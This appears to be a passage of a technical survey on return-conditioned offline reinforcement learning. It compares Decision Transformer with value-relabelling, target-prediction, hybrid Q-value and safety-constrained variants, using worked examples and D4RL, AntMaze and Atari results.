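On the locomotion data, Decision Transformer's average fell from 75.4 to 72.9 when it trained only on the best tenth of trajectories. Omori and colleagues take this as a sign that Decision Transformer can learn from both good and poor trajectories. But the drop is about as large as its standard error, and the results vary by dataset. Filtering raised the score on Hopper medium-replay by 11 points and lowered it on HalfCheetah medium-expert by 15, with a standard deviation of 20 between runs.

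The plain network scored 93.0 on HalfCheetah medium-expert with the same filtered data, so those data were enough to learn a good policy. The transformer's worse result there looks more like unstable training than a lack of information. Poor trajectories may help stabilise a transformer's training without teaching it much about the task.

The Robomimic results suggest the opposite. Removing the failures raised Decision Transformer's success rate on Can from 79% to 89%, a large change compared with standard deviations of 6 and 3 points. Bhargava and colleagues also found that poor trajectories added little. In their tests on sorted data, Decision Transformer needed only about the top 20%, while plain cloning did best with the top 20% to 40% and got worse as more was added. The return input thus protects a policy from bad data, but filtering the data can provide much the same protection.

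### One policy or many

Filtering produces a single policy, so a user who wants a different level of performance has to select other trajectories and train again. A return-conditioned network accepts a new target at test time, so the courier's operator could set the target to 5 or 3 without retraining. This flexibility is of little use when the reward only marks success, because the only other target is failure. With graded returns it could be useful, if the policy achieves the return the user sets.

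## What is gained by adding value estimates or better targets?

Most fixes for return conditioning change the return labels, the length of the history, the target at test time or the trajectories. Others add a learned value function to the training loss. Better targets mainly save the user from searching for a good one, while the largest gains, especially in mazes, come from methods that use Bellman backups.

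### Relabelling returns with learned values

Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, leave Decision Transformer almost unchanged and correct its training labels. They first train conservative Q-learning (CQL) on the dataset, which gives an estimated value V̂(s) for each state. A program then works through each trajectory from the end to the start and computes new returns-to-go:

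Rₜ₋₁ = rₜ₋₁ + max(Rₜ, V̂(sₜ))

If the estimated value of the next state is higher than the return recorded from there, the label uses the estimate. Decision Transformer then trains on the new labels.

In the two operators' courier log, accurate backups give the junction a value of 9. The second operator collected only 4 from there, so the label for the short road changes from 3 to −1 + max(4, 9) = 8. The label for the long road stays at −4 + 9 = 5. A user can now ask for 8 at the depot, and only the short road matches. The road's reward of −1 then raises the target to 9, which matches the bridge.

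The new labels no longer fall by exactly the reward at each step, so the program keeps only the last label in each training sequence and recomputes the earlier ones from the rewards. A sequence that ends at the junction after the short road therefore has targets of 3 and 4. At test time the targets are 8 and 9. This combination never appeared after the short road in training, so a transformer with memory still has to generalise.

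Yamagata and colleagues chose CQL because it tends to underestimate returns, so if its estimate exceeds the recorded return, the recorded behaviour was probably poor. If CQL learns nothing useful and its estimates stay low, the recorded returns are kept.

The table compares the method with both of its components. The Maze2D scores are averages over three mazes, and the locomotion scores are averages over the medium and medium-replay datasets. The grid row gives the total reward for finding a short path after training on 100 random episodes with near-optimal play removed.

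| Test | CQL | Decision Transformer | Q-learning Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 6 × 6 | 40.0 | 15.9 | 42.2 |
| Maze2D, sparse reward | 62.0 | 13.8 | 33.9 |
| Maze2D, dense reward | 78.2 | 23.3 | 54.4 |
| Locomotion, dense reward | 70.7 | 55.6 | 53.6 |
| Locomotion, delayed reward | low | 50.8 | 43.0 |

Relabelling more than doubled Decision Transformer's score in the mazes, but CQL alone scored even higher. On the locomotion tasks with dense rewards, where CQL's value estimates were good, relabelling did not help. With delayed rewards, CQL scored 23.3 on Hopper medium and below 8 on each medium-replay dataset, and relabelling lowered Decision Transformer's average.

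Most of that loss comes from two medium-replay datasets. On Walker2d, the score fell from 51.6 to 29.6 because CQL overestimated the value of most states and the program replaced correct labels with these inflated estimates. A stronger CQL penalty raised the score to 46.9, still below plain Decision Transformer's score.

Yamagata and colleagues also tested stitching more directly by removing the best trajectories from Hopper medium-replay. CQL generally beat the best remaining trajectory, while Decision Transformer never did. With the top 40% or 50% of trajectories removed, relabelling brought Decision Transformer close to CQL.

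The discount factor explains part of the gap in the mazes. CQL used γ = 0.99, so a reward of 1 received 100 steps later contributes 0.37 to the value but 1 to the return-to-go. The value estimates are therefore too low to replace many poor labels. When the researchers also discounted the labels, the average score with sparse rewards rose from 33.9 to 64.5, about level with CQL. However, they used a different discount factor for the largest maze and chose settings by running policies in the simulator.

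### Forgetting part of the history

A transformer with memory tends to follow a poor start with a poor continuation. *Elastic Decision Transformer* (2023), by Yueh-Hua Wu, Xiaolong Wang and Masashi Hamaya, addresses this by varying how much history it uses. At each step, it estimates the highest return that could follow given the last state, the last two states, and so on up to a set maximum, then keeps the history length with the highest estimate.

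Suppose the courier robot has just taken the short road. In the log, every trip with that history continues with the detour, for a return-to-go of 4. If the context contains only the junction, the highest return-to-go is 9, so the model drops the depot from its context and can take the bridge. After the long road, the highest return-to-go is 9 with or without the depot in the context, so the model can keep the longer history.

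This helps only once the robot is on the short road. At the depot, the robot has no history to discard, and the highest recorded return, 5, still leads it to choose the long road. The method also has to compare several history lengths before every action.

### Asking for the highest return on record

Another fix replaces the user's target with a prediction of the highest return that the data support from the current state. Zifeng Zhuang and colleagues used this prediction in a transformer called Reinformer in 2024. Liu and colleagues analysed the idea and developed their own version, Reinforced RCSL.

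Their example has one state, three steps and three actions. The log contains three trajectories, each repeating a single action. The table gives the reward at each step, with the return-to-go in brackets.

| Action | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 70 (80) | 0 (10) | 10 (10) |
| a₂ | 65 (81) | 15 (16) | 1 (1) |
| a₃ | 40 (75) | 20 (35) | 15 (15) |

The full returns are 80, 81 and 75. With a target of 81, ordinary return conditioning takes a₂ at every step and earns 81. Reinforced RCSL also takes a₂ at step 1, because 81 is the highest return-to-go there. At step 2, it looks up the highest return-to-go again, finds 35, and switches to a₃. At step 3, the highest is 15, so it takes a₃ again. The total is 65 + 20 + 15 = 100.

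The best possible total is 105, from a₁ followed by a₃ twice (70 + 20 + 15). Reinforced RCSL misses it because the trajectory that began with a₁ continued with poor actions, which reduced its label at step 1 to 80.

Liu and colleagues call the target in each state the *in-distribution optimal return-to-go*:

f*(s, h) = max over τ of g_h(τ)

Here τ ranges over the trajectories that the behaviour policy can produce and that are in state s at step h, and g_h(τ) is the return-to-go from that step. "In-distribution" means the behaviour policy has a nonzero chance of collecting this return from that state. The resulting policy, π*_β, takes each action with the probability that the behaviour policy took it, given the state, the step and a return-to-go of f*(s, h).

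Their Theorem 4.1 states that

J(π*_β) ≥ J(π_f)

for every conditioning function f that uses only such returns and falls by exactly the reward received. The proof starts with the best trajectory in the data. At each later state, the policy either continues with a return-to-go as good as that trajectory's or switches to a higher one, so the total can't fall below the original return. In the example, the total rises from 81 to 100.

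The theorem's statement doesn't mention randomness, but its proof relies on a deterministic environment. The inequality is false in the earlier choice between a safe return of 0.9 and a gamble on 1, because π*_β always gambles and does worse than a policy with a fixed target of 0.9. Liu and colleagues extend their error bounds to random environments, but those bounds only measure how close a trained policy is to π*_β. They acknowledge that π*_β can be arbitrarily poor in such environments and leave this as an open problem.

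The data requirements resemble those of ordinary return conditioning. The behaviour policy must collect the highest return with at least some minimum probability c̃ in every state that the data cover. If a network estimates f*, the error bound gains an extra term that grows with the estimation error and with how sharply the policy changes with the target.

### Expectile regression

With a small number of states, a program can look up the highest return-to-go. With continuous states, a network has to estimate it, and ordinary regression would give the average instead. *Expectile regression*, which IQL uses for its value estimates, shifts the result upwards by penalising errors unequally. The network f̂ minimises

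Σ w · (g − f̂(s, h))², with w = α if g > f̂(s, h), and w = 1 − α otherwise

At α = 0.5, expectile regression is ordinary regression. At α = 0.99, an estimate that is too low is penalized 99 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. Reinformer and Elastic Decision Transformer both use this method.

At step 2 of the example, the returns-to-go are 10, 16 and 35. If they are equally common, their average is 20.3, and their expectile is 31.0 at α = 0.9 and 34.6 at α = 0.99. The expectile approaches 35 as α approaches 1 but never reaches it, and the data contain no return of 34.6. Liu and colleagues use this gap to prove that a policy will fail if its target must match a return in the data exactly. A neural network would probably treat 34.6 much like 35, so the objection is weaker in practice.

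They prefer *quantile regression*, which replaces the squared error with the absolute error and estimates the value below which a share α of the returns lie. In the example, any α between 2/3 and 1 gives exactly 35. Liu and colleagues prove that, with enough data from a deterministic environment without tied returns, any α above 1 − c̃/2 recovers the right target in every state.

The condition on α means that rarer successes need a higher α. Liu and colleagues tested this with a point mass that had to combine two kinds of trajectory to reach a goal. When 10% of the trajectories reached the goal, α = 0.95 worked and α = 0.85 failed. When only 1% did, α = 0.99 worked and α = 0.90 failed. The user has to choose α instead of a target return, without knowing how rare the best returns are.

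A very high α can also make the estimate follow outliers. Raising α from 0.99 to 0.999 improved the average locomotion score from 66.9 to 69.3 with quantile regression, but the score stayed at about 65 with expectile regression.

### Scores with better targets

Liu and colleagues added predicted targets to RvS and to Decision Transformer. The table averages their D4RL results over nine locomotion datasets, two small AntMaze datasets and two medium ones, with five training runs each. The fixed target for RvS is 90% of the way from a random policy's return to an expert's.

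| Method | Locomotion | AntMaze, small | AntMaze, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| RvS, fixed target | 58.2 | 56.9 | under 1 |
| RvS, predicted target (quantile) | 66.9 | 61.3 | under 1 |
| Decision Transformer | 74.7 | 56.1 | 0 |
| Decision Transformer, predicted target (expectile) | 76.5 | 68.0 | 2.5 |

Much of the improvement for RvS comes from avoiding bad targets. Liu and colleagues tried three fixed targets, and choosing the best one for each dataset would give RvS an average of 65.2, close to the 66.9 with predicted targets. Emmons and colleagues had reached 71.7 with a return-conditioned RvS by tuning the target for each task. Predicted targets remove the need for trial runs, which is valuable offline, but these scores don't show that predicted targets lead to a better policy than a well-chosen fixed target.

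For Decision Transformer, the gain on locomotion is less than 2 points, and more than half of it comes from Walker2d medium. The new version also includes a term from Reinformer that encourages varied actions. The baseline scores match those in the original paper, which did not use this term, so the predicted target may account for only part of the gain.

In the harder medium mazes, predicted targets raised Decision Transformer's success rate from 0% to only 2.5%. One possible reason is that few recorded walks went on to reach the goal, so the highest recorded return from many states is still zero.

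### Repeated relabelling

To find the best route in their three-step example, Liu and colleagues extend the method with a relabelling rule. Going backwards through each trajectory, a program replaces every return-to-go with

g̃_h = r_h + max(f*(s_h+1, h+1), g̃_h+1)

where f* is the highest label in the next state before the current pass, and g̃_h+1 is the new label of the next step. This is the rule of Yamagata and colleagues with the highest label on record in place of the CQL estimate.

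One pass through the example gives these labels:

| Action | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 105 | 15 | 10 |
| a₂ | 100 | 30 | 1 |
| a₃ | 75 | 35 | 15 |

The new label for a₁ at step 1 is 70 + max(35, 15) = 105. It no longer depends on the poor actions that followed a₁ in the log. The policy now chooses a₁, then a₃ twice, and earns 105.

In general, an episode of H steps may need H − 1 passes. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, the result is the best policy that uses only actions the behaviour policy takes. After the last pass, each label equals the highest Q-value its action has under any such policy.

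The multi-pass version amounts to dynamic programming, and the paper's appendix describes it as exactly that in deterministic environments. The main text distinguishes the two on the grounds that each pass uses only labels already available from the previous one, but repeated Bellman backups also start from rough estimates and improve them each round. The claim to surpass ordinary return conditioning without dynamic programming therefore applies only to the single-step version, which also produced the D4RL scores above.

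In a large problem, a network would have to relearn the highest labels after every pass, so errors could accumulate as they do in Q-learning. The rule is also less suitable for random environments than a true Bellman backup, because it uses the luckiest recorded outcome instead of averaging over possible next states.

### Generating new trajectories

Zhou and colleagues propose adding the missing trajectories to the data. Their method learns a model of the environment and a clone of the behaviour policy, runs the clone in the model, and trains a return-conditioned policy on the simulated trajectories.

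A clone of the two operators mixes their habits, so if the model is accurate, 24% of its simulated trips have a return of 8. Return coverage for a target of 8 therefore rises from 0 to 0.24 without any Bellman backups.

The clone must still find the good combination by chance. In the four-state problem, where only one trajectory in 20 billion has a high enough return, simulation would need about as many attempts as real data collection. Model errors are another risk. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can cross the stream, the simulated trips with the highest returns will include that mistake, and a high target will select those trips.

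Charles Hepburn and Giovanni Montana proposed a related method in 2022. According to Yamagata and colleagues, it joins trajectories using a learned model and a value function.

### Adding a value term to the loss

Shengchao Hu and colleagues took a more direct approach in 2024 with the *Q-value regularised transformer* (QT). It learns a Q-function alongside the policy and rewards the policy for choosing actions with high Q-values. In the simplified form analysed by Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, the loss is

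E[ ‖π(s, R) − a‖² − η · Q(s, π(s, R)) ]

where R is the return in the data, a is the recorded action and η sets the weight of the value term. Without the input R, this is the objective of TD3+BC with the sign reversed. QT also uses the Q-function at test time to choose among actions predicted for different target returns.

For the courier, the imitation term still links a return of 5 with the long road. But the Q-function gives the short road a value of 8, so the second term pulls the policy towards that road. The policy can then choose a different road from the one logged for that return. However, errors in the Q-function can again affect the actions, a problem that ordinary return conditioning avoids.

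Liu and colleagues provide evidence on the effect of this term by combining their predicted targets with QT's policy training. The locomotion average rose from 76.5 to 84.8, and the score on the medium "diverse" maze rose from 2.4 to 50.2. Both comparisons use expectile regression for the target, so the large gain in the maze must come from what QT adds, above all its Q-function.

QT itself still scored higher, with 89.8 on locomotion and 59.3 on the same maze. The locomotion difference comes mainly from Hopper medium and HalfCheetah medium-expert. So a better-defined target does not make up for differences in the rest of the method.

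### Training the value function and the policy together

Yang and Zhang's hybrid, *Q-ALIGN DT*, uses the Q-function to rank actions, so that a higher target should never lead to an action with a lower Q-value.

1. The Q-function learns from Bellman backups. The next action in the backup comes from the sequence model, with its target raised by a fixed amount. The higher target makes the model propose better actions, so the Q-function learns the value of a better policy than the one in the data.
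2. The sequence model learns to predict the recorded states and actions. It also predicts actions for a copy of the sequence in which all targets are shifted by a random amount. If the higher target gives an action with a lower Q-value, the loss increases by the difference. If the order is correct, the loss doesn't change.

A better ranking changes the proposed actions, which then change the next backups. Yang and Zhang prove that the Q-function stays close to the value of the behaviour policy with no increase in the target, and converges to the best values possible with the actions in the data when the increase is large enough. The proof assumes exact updates, and in practice a large increase can destabilise training.

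The sequence model's imitation loss and ranking loss can conflict, as the courier's log shows. At the depot, the data link a return of 3 with the short road and a return of 5 with the long road. Once the Q-function values the short road at 8 and the long road at 5, the higher return is paired with the worse action. The imitation loss rewards the model for reproducing this pairing, while the ranking loss penalises it. The log has no actions to imitate for a target of 8, so only the ranking loss applies there, and it favours the short road.

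Yang and Zhang prove a general version of this for an idealised learner and data that include every action. For a very high target, Q-ALIGN DT and QT both choose the action with the highest Q-value, so a user who only wants the highest possible return is using them much like a value-based method. The target return matters more to a user who wants intermediate levels of performance.

The experiments confirm that most of the gain comes from the Q-function. On HalfCheetah medium, the ranking loss raised the score from 42.8 to 65.5. Freezing the Q-function after its initial training lowered the average score over the nine locomotion datasets from 95.2 to 89.0. Removing a convolution layer added to the transformer barely changed the score.

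The ranking loss deliberately gives the model no reward for widening gaps that are already in the right order. In a variant that did, the score fell from 102.5 to 42.9 on Hopper medium and from 95.1 to 14.3 on Walker2d medium. Pushing the policy hard towards high Q-values can therefore ruin it, as in ordinary offline value learning. Random noise in the Q-function did little harm on the two datasets where Yang and Zhang tested it, probably because the method uses only the order of the values to decide when to correct the policy.

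Training took about 6 hours 22 minutes, compared with 6 hours 7 minutes for QT and 4 hours 36 minutes for Decision Transformer. The user also has to set the weight of the ranking loss, the size of the random shifts and the increase in the target, and some of these settings differ between datasets.

### Do hybrids beat value-based methods?

The table averages the scores that Yang and Zhang report. They took most of the scores for competing methods from earlier papers. QCS is another hybrid from 2024, and Decision ConvFormer is a purely supervised method that replaces attention with convolution.

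| Method | Bellman backups | Locomotion | AntMaze, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | No | 76.2 | 2.8 |
| Decision ConvFormer | No | 82.2 | 30.4 |
| TD3+BC | Yes | 75.3 | 6.8 |
| IQL | Yes | 76.5 | 70.6 |
| QT | Yes | 89.8 | 70.5 |
| QCS | Yes | 90.3 | 80.6 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | Yes | 95.2 | 80.9 |

Supervised learning alone can do well on locomotion, where Decision ConvFormer beats both IQL and TD3+BC. In the medium mazes, however, Decision ConvFormer scores less than half as much as IQL. TD3+BC uses Bellman backups but fails in these mazes, so Bellman backups don't guarantee success.

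The hybrids clearly beat the value-based methods in the table on locomotion. In the medium mazes, QT only matches IQL, while Q-ALIGN DT beats IQL by about 10 points, with standard errors of 5 to 7 points on its individual maze scores. Q-ALIGN DT also uses IQL to train its initial Q-function for AntMaze, so its result there builds on the method it is compared with. Even with this initial training, its predicted Q-values correlated with actual returns at only 0.36 and 0.26 on the two small-maze datasets, compared with 0.94 on Hopper medium. Yang and Zhang acknowledge that sparse rewards remain a weakness.

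The locomotion lead depends partly on when researchers measure the score. At the last training iteration, Q-ALIGN DT averaged about 92, and QT averaged 83.2 instead of 89.8. On Hopper medium, QT scored 63.2, against 96.9 in its original paper. CQL, a value-based method from 2020, averaged 83.6 in runs by Bhargava and colleagues, so QT's advantage over it may disappear if nobody can test the policy during training and keep the best version. Q-ALIGN DT's advantage is larger and more likely to hold.

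These results don't establish that hybrids beat the strongest value-based methods. The value-based methods in Yang and Zhang's comparison, IQL, TD3+BC and CQL, all date from 2020 or 2021. The comparison omits the large mazes and the improved version of TD3+BC from *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*. QT's lead over TD3+BC suggests that a transformer with a return input can improve value learning, but the two methods also differ in how they choose actions at test time. A fairer test would train the same transformer and Q-function with and without the return input.

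## What return should one ask for, and does the policy deliver it?

A return-conditioned policy can't act without a target return, whereas a value-based method picks the action with the highest estimated value and needs no target from the user. In the single operator's courier log, a target of 3 makes the robot take the short road and the detour, although the same policy would earn 8 if the user asked for 8. No trip in the log earned 20, so the result of asking for 20 depends on how the network extrapolates.

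Value-based methods have settings of their own, such as the strength of the penalty in conservative Q-learning (CQL), but changing those means training again.

### How researchers choose the target

In 2021, Chen and colleagues set the target at about an expert's return for Hopper (3,600) and Walker2d (5,000). For HalfCheetah, they found that a target of 6,000, half the expert return, worked better because the returns in its datasets are relatively low. On Atari, they used roughly the highest return in the data for Breakout and Pong, and five times the highest return for Qbert and Seaquest. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) uses targets twice as high for Hopper (7,200) and HalfCheetah (12,000), but warns that a target can be too high as well as too low.

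Finding the better target takes trial runs, which are impossible with only a fixed log, and the gain from using it can be large. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, choosing the best of three targets for each dataset raised RvS's locomotion score by 7 points, more than CQL's lead over Decision Transformer on the same tasks. A comparison is therefore unfair if only the return-conditioned method gets such trials.

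Very high targets are harmless if the network responds to them as it does to the highest returns in its training data. Chen and colleagues report that on Seaquest, Decision Transformer could sometimes extrapolate to returns above the best episode in its data, but their published numbers make this hard to check. The Seaquest target of 1,450 is about five times the highest return in the data, which puts that maximum near 290. Yet plain behavior cloning on the same data scored 969 points, and it is unlikely to average three times the best return in the data it imitates. The targets and the scores may be in different units.

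### How closely returns follow targets

Chen and colleagues also varied the target over a wide range on Atari and on the medium-replay locomotion data. The obtained return was highly correlated with the target on every task, and the two matched almost perfectly on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Correlation alone is a weak test, though, because a policy that always delivers half the requested return also has a correlation of 1.

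*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) uses the gap itself as the measure:

E[ |R_target − Σ rₜ| ]

"Return-Aligned Decision Transformer" concludes that Decision Transformer does not align the actual return with the target, and changes the architecture to reduce the gap. The new model, RADT, adds an attention layer to each transformer block to strengthen the influence of the target return.

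Yang and Zhang compared six models on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets. They raised the target in steps of 100 points from the lowest to the highest reference return in D4RL, ran 30 episodes for each target, and converted everything to normalised scores. Their error measure is

M = √( (1/n) Σ (obtained score − requested score)² )

where the sum runs over the n targets. The table averages their results over the three datasets for each robot. QT and QCS are the hybrids that push the policy towards actions with high Q-values, while Q-ALIGN DT uses Q-values to put actions for different targets in the right order.

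| Model | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 26.6 | 14.8 | 22.7 |
| Decision ConvFormer | 25.1 | 13.6 | 14.8 |
| RADT | 31.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| QT | 25.9 | 30.8 | 46.0 |
| QCS | 33.7 | 28.2 | 36.6 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 10.5 | 10.1 | 6.5 |

If the targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a policy that always scores 50 has an error of 100/√12, or about 29. On HalfCheetah medium, a policy that always scored 43, the usual level in those data, would have an error of about 30. Decision Transformer's error was 29.2, so it practically ignored its target there. Yang and Zhang's plots also show almost no response to the target on HalfCheetah. On the medium-replay version, they measured an error of 30.9, which contradicts the near-perfect match that Chen and colleagues reported. Differences in code or in the range of targets might explain the conflict, but no one has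 isolated either as the cause.

Part of the error comes from the data rather than from how well the model follows its targets. One mediocre policy produced all the medium data, but the targets go up to expert level. Q-ALIGN DT's best score on HalfCheetah medium is about 65. If the model hit every target up to 65 exactly and stayed at 65 for all higher ones, its error would be 12.0. The measured error was 12.4, so nearly all of it could come from targets that the model can't reach.

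QT has the opposite problem, because it achieves a high return whatever the user requests. The target therefore gives the user almost no control over the result. On Walker2d medium-expert, QT's error was 63.7, close to the 69 for a policy that always delivers QT's top score of 112.6. A high benchmark score is thus no evidence that a policy delivers the return requested.

The architecture matters too. When Yang and Zhang removed the convolution layer from Q-ALIGN DT, its average error rose from 9.1 to 12.8, though its best scores hardly changed. They suspect ordinary attention makes too little use of the return token.

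They also offer a theoretical reason why ordering the actions should help. Suppose there is one state, with three possible targets and three actions that have different Q-values. A deterministic policy can assign actions to targets in 3³ = 27 ways, but only 10 of these never give a higher target a worse action. The bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues depends on the number of policies a model can represent, so ruling out the other 17 tightens it. The gain is modest because the bound depends only on the fourth root of the logarithm of that number. The gain also depends on the Q-values ranking the actions correctly.

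Matching the target return is useful when the return stands for something else the user cares about. HalfCheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for its movements, so the target return can work as a speed setting. Yang and Zhang trained models on HalfCheetah medium-expert data, then tested them on a task that requires the robot to run at a given speed. They changed only the target return, which they calculated from the speed by linear interpolation. Scores on this task are negative, and closer to zero is better. Q-ALIGN DT scored −142, Decision Transformer −765 and QT −825. Prompt-DT, a version of Decision Transformer trained on the speed task itself, scored −188 without demonstrations at test time and −39 with five steps of expert demonstration.

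### Taking the return out of the token sequence

A third of Decision Transformer's tokens are returns, each of which is a single number. SlimDT, the 2026 model in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, keeps only the states and actions in the sequence, which shortens a context of K steps from 3K tokens to 2K. Attention computation grows with the square of the sequence length, so it falls from about 9K² to 4K². A separate module adds the return, either before or after the transformer processes the states.

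On the locomotion tasks, the best version adds the return after the transformer, where it only rescales and shifts the features for the current step. This version averages 82.6, compared with 76.2 for Decision Transformer, even though its attention layers never process a return. These tasks apparently don't require a history of return tokens. The size of the improvement is less certain, because eight of the nine Decision Transformer scores are identical to those published in 2021, so the comparison probably mixes new runs with copied results. More than half of the lead also comes from one task, Hopper medium.

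The same module failed on tasks with a simulated hand, such as hammering a nail and opening a door. Those tasks needed *cross-attention*, which combines the states with the returns from the whole context. The paper's explanation is that a sequence of returns-to-go also records past rewards. If the target falls from 8 to 3 between two steps, the reward must have been 5, and a sudden reward may reveal an event that is hard to detect from the states. A model can therefore depend heavily on its return tokens without using them as a target.

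SlimDT averages 53.1 on the hand tasks, compared with 32.2 for Decision Transformer. But SlimDT's figure uses the best of eight versions for each dataset, and the best single version averages 48.3. All these tests use one high target return per task. They show that the model can score well with less input from the return, but they don't test whether it would deliver a lower return on request.

### Letting the model propose the target

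Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained a single model on 41 Atari games, where choosing targets by hand would be laborious. They placed the return after the observation in the token sequence, so the model learns to predict the return from the current screen. At every step, the program samples a target R with probability proportional to

P_θ(R | history) · exp( κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low) )

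The first factor is the model's prediction of how likely the return R is from this point. The second represents the probability that behaviour with a return of R is expert behaviour, and it increases with R. R_low and R_high are the lowest and highest possible returns. By Bayes' rule, the product gives the distribution of returns for expert play. The model then predicts an action for a target return sampled from this distribution.

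In the single operator's courier log, the returns 0, 3, 5 and 8 have probabilities of 0.24, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.24 at the depot. With R_low = 0, R_high = 8 and κ = 10, the value Lee and colleagues used, the formula raises the probability of a target of 8 from 24% to about 96%. In the two operators' log, a return of 8 has probability 0 at the depot, and multiplying by the second factor leaves it at 0. The method favours high targets but avoids those to which the model assigns zero probability. It cannot distinguish high returns that were due to luck from those that were not.

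*Reward-Conditioned Policies* used a similar exponential weight in 2019, but applied it to returns across the whole dataset. Here the weight applies to a new prediction at every step, so the target adapts to how the game is going. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) contrasts this prediction with Decision Transformer, which relies on a person to set the target.

The data came from two DQN training runs per game and covered all stages from beginner to expert, 4.1 billion steps in total. The 200-million-parameter model reached 126% of human performance, compared with 101% for the dataset. Both figures are interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the games by score. Lee and colleagues also report that imitating the mixed data without favouring high returns did not consistently produce expert play.

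Agents trained on a single game still did better, and training was so slow that Lee and colleagues ran it only once. The 101% figure describes the dataset as a whole, so the result doesn't show that the model beat the best recorded games. The user still has to set κ, but one value worked for all the games.

### Targets under a safety limit

Some tasks also assign a safety cost to events such as collisions or speeding, and the average cost must stay below a limit. *Constrained Decision Transformer* takes one target for reward and one for cost, and subtracts each reward and cost from its target as it occurs. A typical user asks for the highest reward in the data and a cost equal to the limit. Exceeding the cost target may be dangerous, although exceeding the reward target is welcome. Wachi and colleagues plotted actual costs against requested ones and found that some policies exceeded the requested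 cost, some stayed far below it, and some did one or the other depending on the target.

Their method, *Provably Lifetime Safe RL* (PLS), leaves the trained network unchanged and searches for a better pair of targets:

1. The user supplies a cautious pair of targets that is known to respect the limit.
2. The program runs the policy with this pair and measures the average reward and cost.
3. It fits a *Gaussian process* to each of the two measurements. This statistical model gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every untested pair.
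4. It tests further pairs that should be safe even on a pessimistic estimate, starting with uncertain ones that could reveal more safe pairs.
5. Once the uncertainty is small enough, it picks the safe pair with the highest optimistic estimate of reward.

A new pair z′ counts as safe if some pair z already in the safe set satisfies

u(z) + L · d(z, z′) ≤ b

where u(z) is the upper estimate of the cost, d is the distance between the pairs, L is the fastest rate at which the cost can change with distance, and b is the limit. If the limit is 20, the upper estimate is 14 and L is 2, every pair within a distance of 3 is safe to test. The upper estimate is deliberately cautious. With 100 candidate pairs and an allowed failure probability of 5%, it starts about four standard deviations above the mean estimate.

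Wachi and colleagues prove that, with at least the chosen probability, every pair the program tests stays within the limit. The proof requires a safe starting pair, a correct value of L and Gaussian processes that describe the policy well. The limit applies to the expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed it. The method also finds nearly the best targets for the given network, though a different policy could do better.

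In tests on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 20, PLS was the only one of seven methods to respect the limit on all of them. Constrained Decision Transformer with the usual targets broke it on two, and on one of those the cost was more than twice the limit. On a Hopper task where speeding counts as a cost, better targets raised the normalised reward from 0.68 to 0.83 while keeping the cost within the limit. Unlike the other methods, PLS was allowed trial runs, so it isn't purely offline. It searches over only two numbers, so it needs far fewer runs than learning a policy online. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few of these runs may be unsafe in practice.

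*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the training instead. It first extends the bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues to two targets. The error again grows with ε(1/α + 2)H², but α is now the probability that the behaviour policy achieves both the requested return and the requested cost in the same trajectory. If each occurs independently in a tenth of trajectories, only one trajectory in a hundred has both. The combination is even rarer when the behaviour that earns reward also incurs cost, as when fast driving causes most of the collisions. Asking for a high return and a low cost can therefore fail even when the data contain plenty of examples of each.

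As printed, the paper's cost inequality only limits how far the actual cost falls below the target, but safety requires a limit on how far it rises above the target. The same argument should give that limit, because the policy rarely misses its target and the cost of each miss is limited.

Their model, RCDT, gives more weight to trajectories with high returns and low costs, adds a Q-value term to the loss, and penalises the cost predicted by a second learned value function. The penalty grows during training when the predicted cost is above a reference level. A user can still change the cost target after training, so Bai and colleagues tested one trained policy per task at three limits. A cost of 1 in the table is exactly at the limit.

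| Tasks | Constrained Decision Transformer, reward | RCDT, reward | Constrained Decision Transformer, cost | RCDT, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym, 17 tasks | 0.55 | 0.59 | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| BulletSafetyGym, 8 tasks | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| MetaDrive, 9 driving tasks | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

RCDT exceeded the limit on 5 of the 34 tasks, compared with 11 for Constrained Decision Transformer. Each task's result is an average over the three limits, so a policy that counts as safe may still exceed the strictest one. RCDT also depends on learned values for both reward and cost, and has no guarantee like that of PLS.

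### Asking for more and learning from the result

An agent that can collect new data can use a high target to find better behaviour. *Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) first trains on a fixed dataset, then repeats a cycle much like that of upside-down reinforcement learning, in which it explores with a high target return and relabels every new trajectory with the return it actually achieved.

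Suppose we give a target of 8 to a courier policy trained on the two operators' log. The log has no example of this return, and suppose the policy therefore mixes the operators' habits as a clone would. About 24 of 100 trips then return 8 and enter the data with that label, so the next policy can train on examples that the original log lacked. About 24 other trips take the long road and the detour. These are labeled 0, so the network learns from them how to earn 0, not 8.

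Zheng and colleagues found that a fixed exploration target worked better than both much larger targets and a schedule based on the best returns so far. The user therefore has to choose one more target, which must be ambitious but not too far out of reach.

Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, show in theory that online finetuning is hampered when the target is far from the return the policy can expect. For example, if a policy earns about 100 points when the user asks for 3,000, relabelling produces more examples of how to earn 100. The policy can then get better at reaching 3,000 only if the network generalises from those examples. In experiments, Online Decision Transformer performed poorly after training on low-reward data. Yan and colleagues got better results by adding gradients from TD3, a value-based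 method. These gradients indicate which actions would raise the return, even when no trajectory has reached the target.

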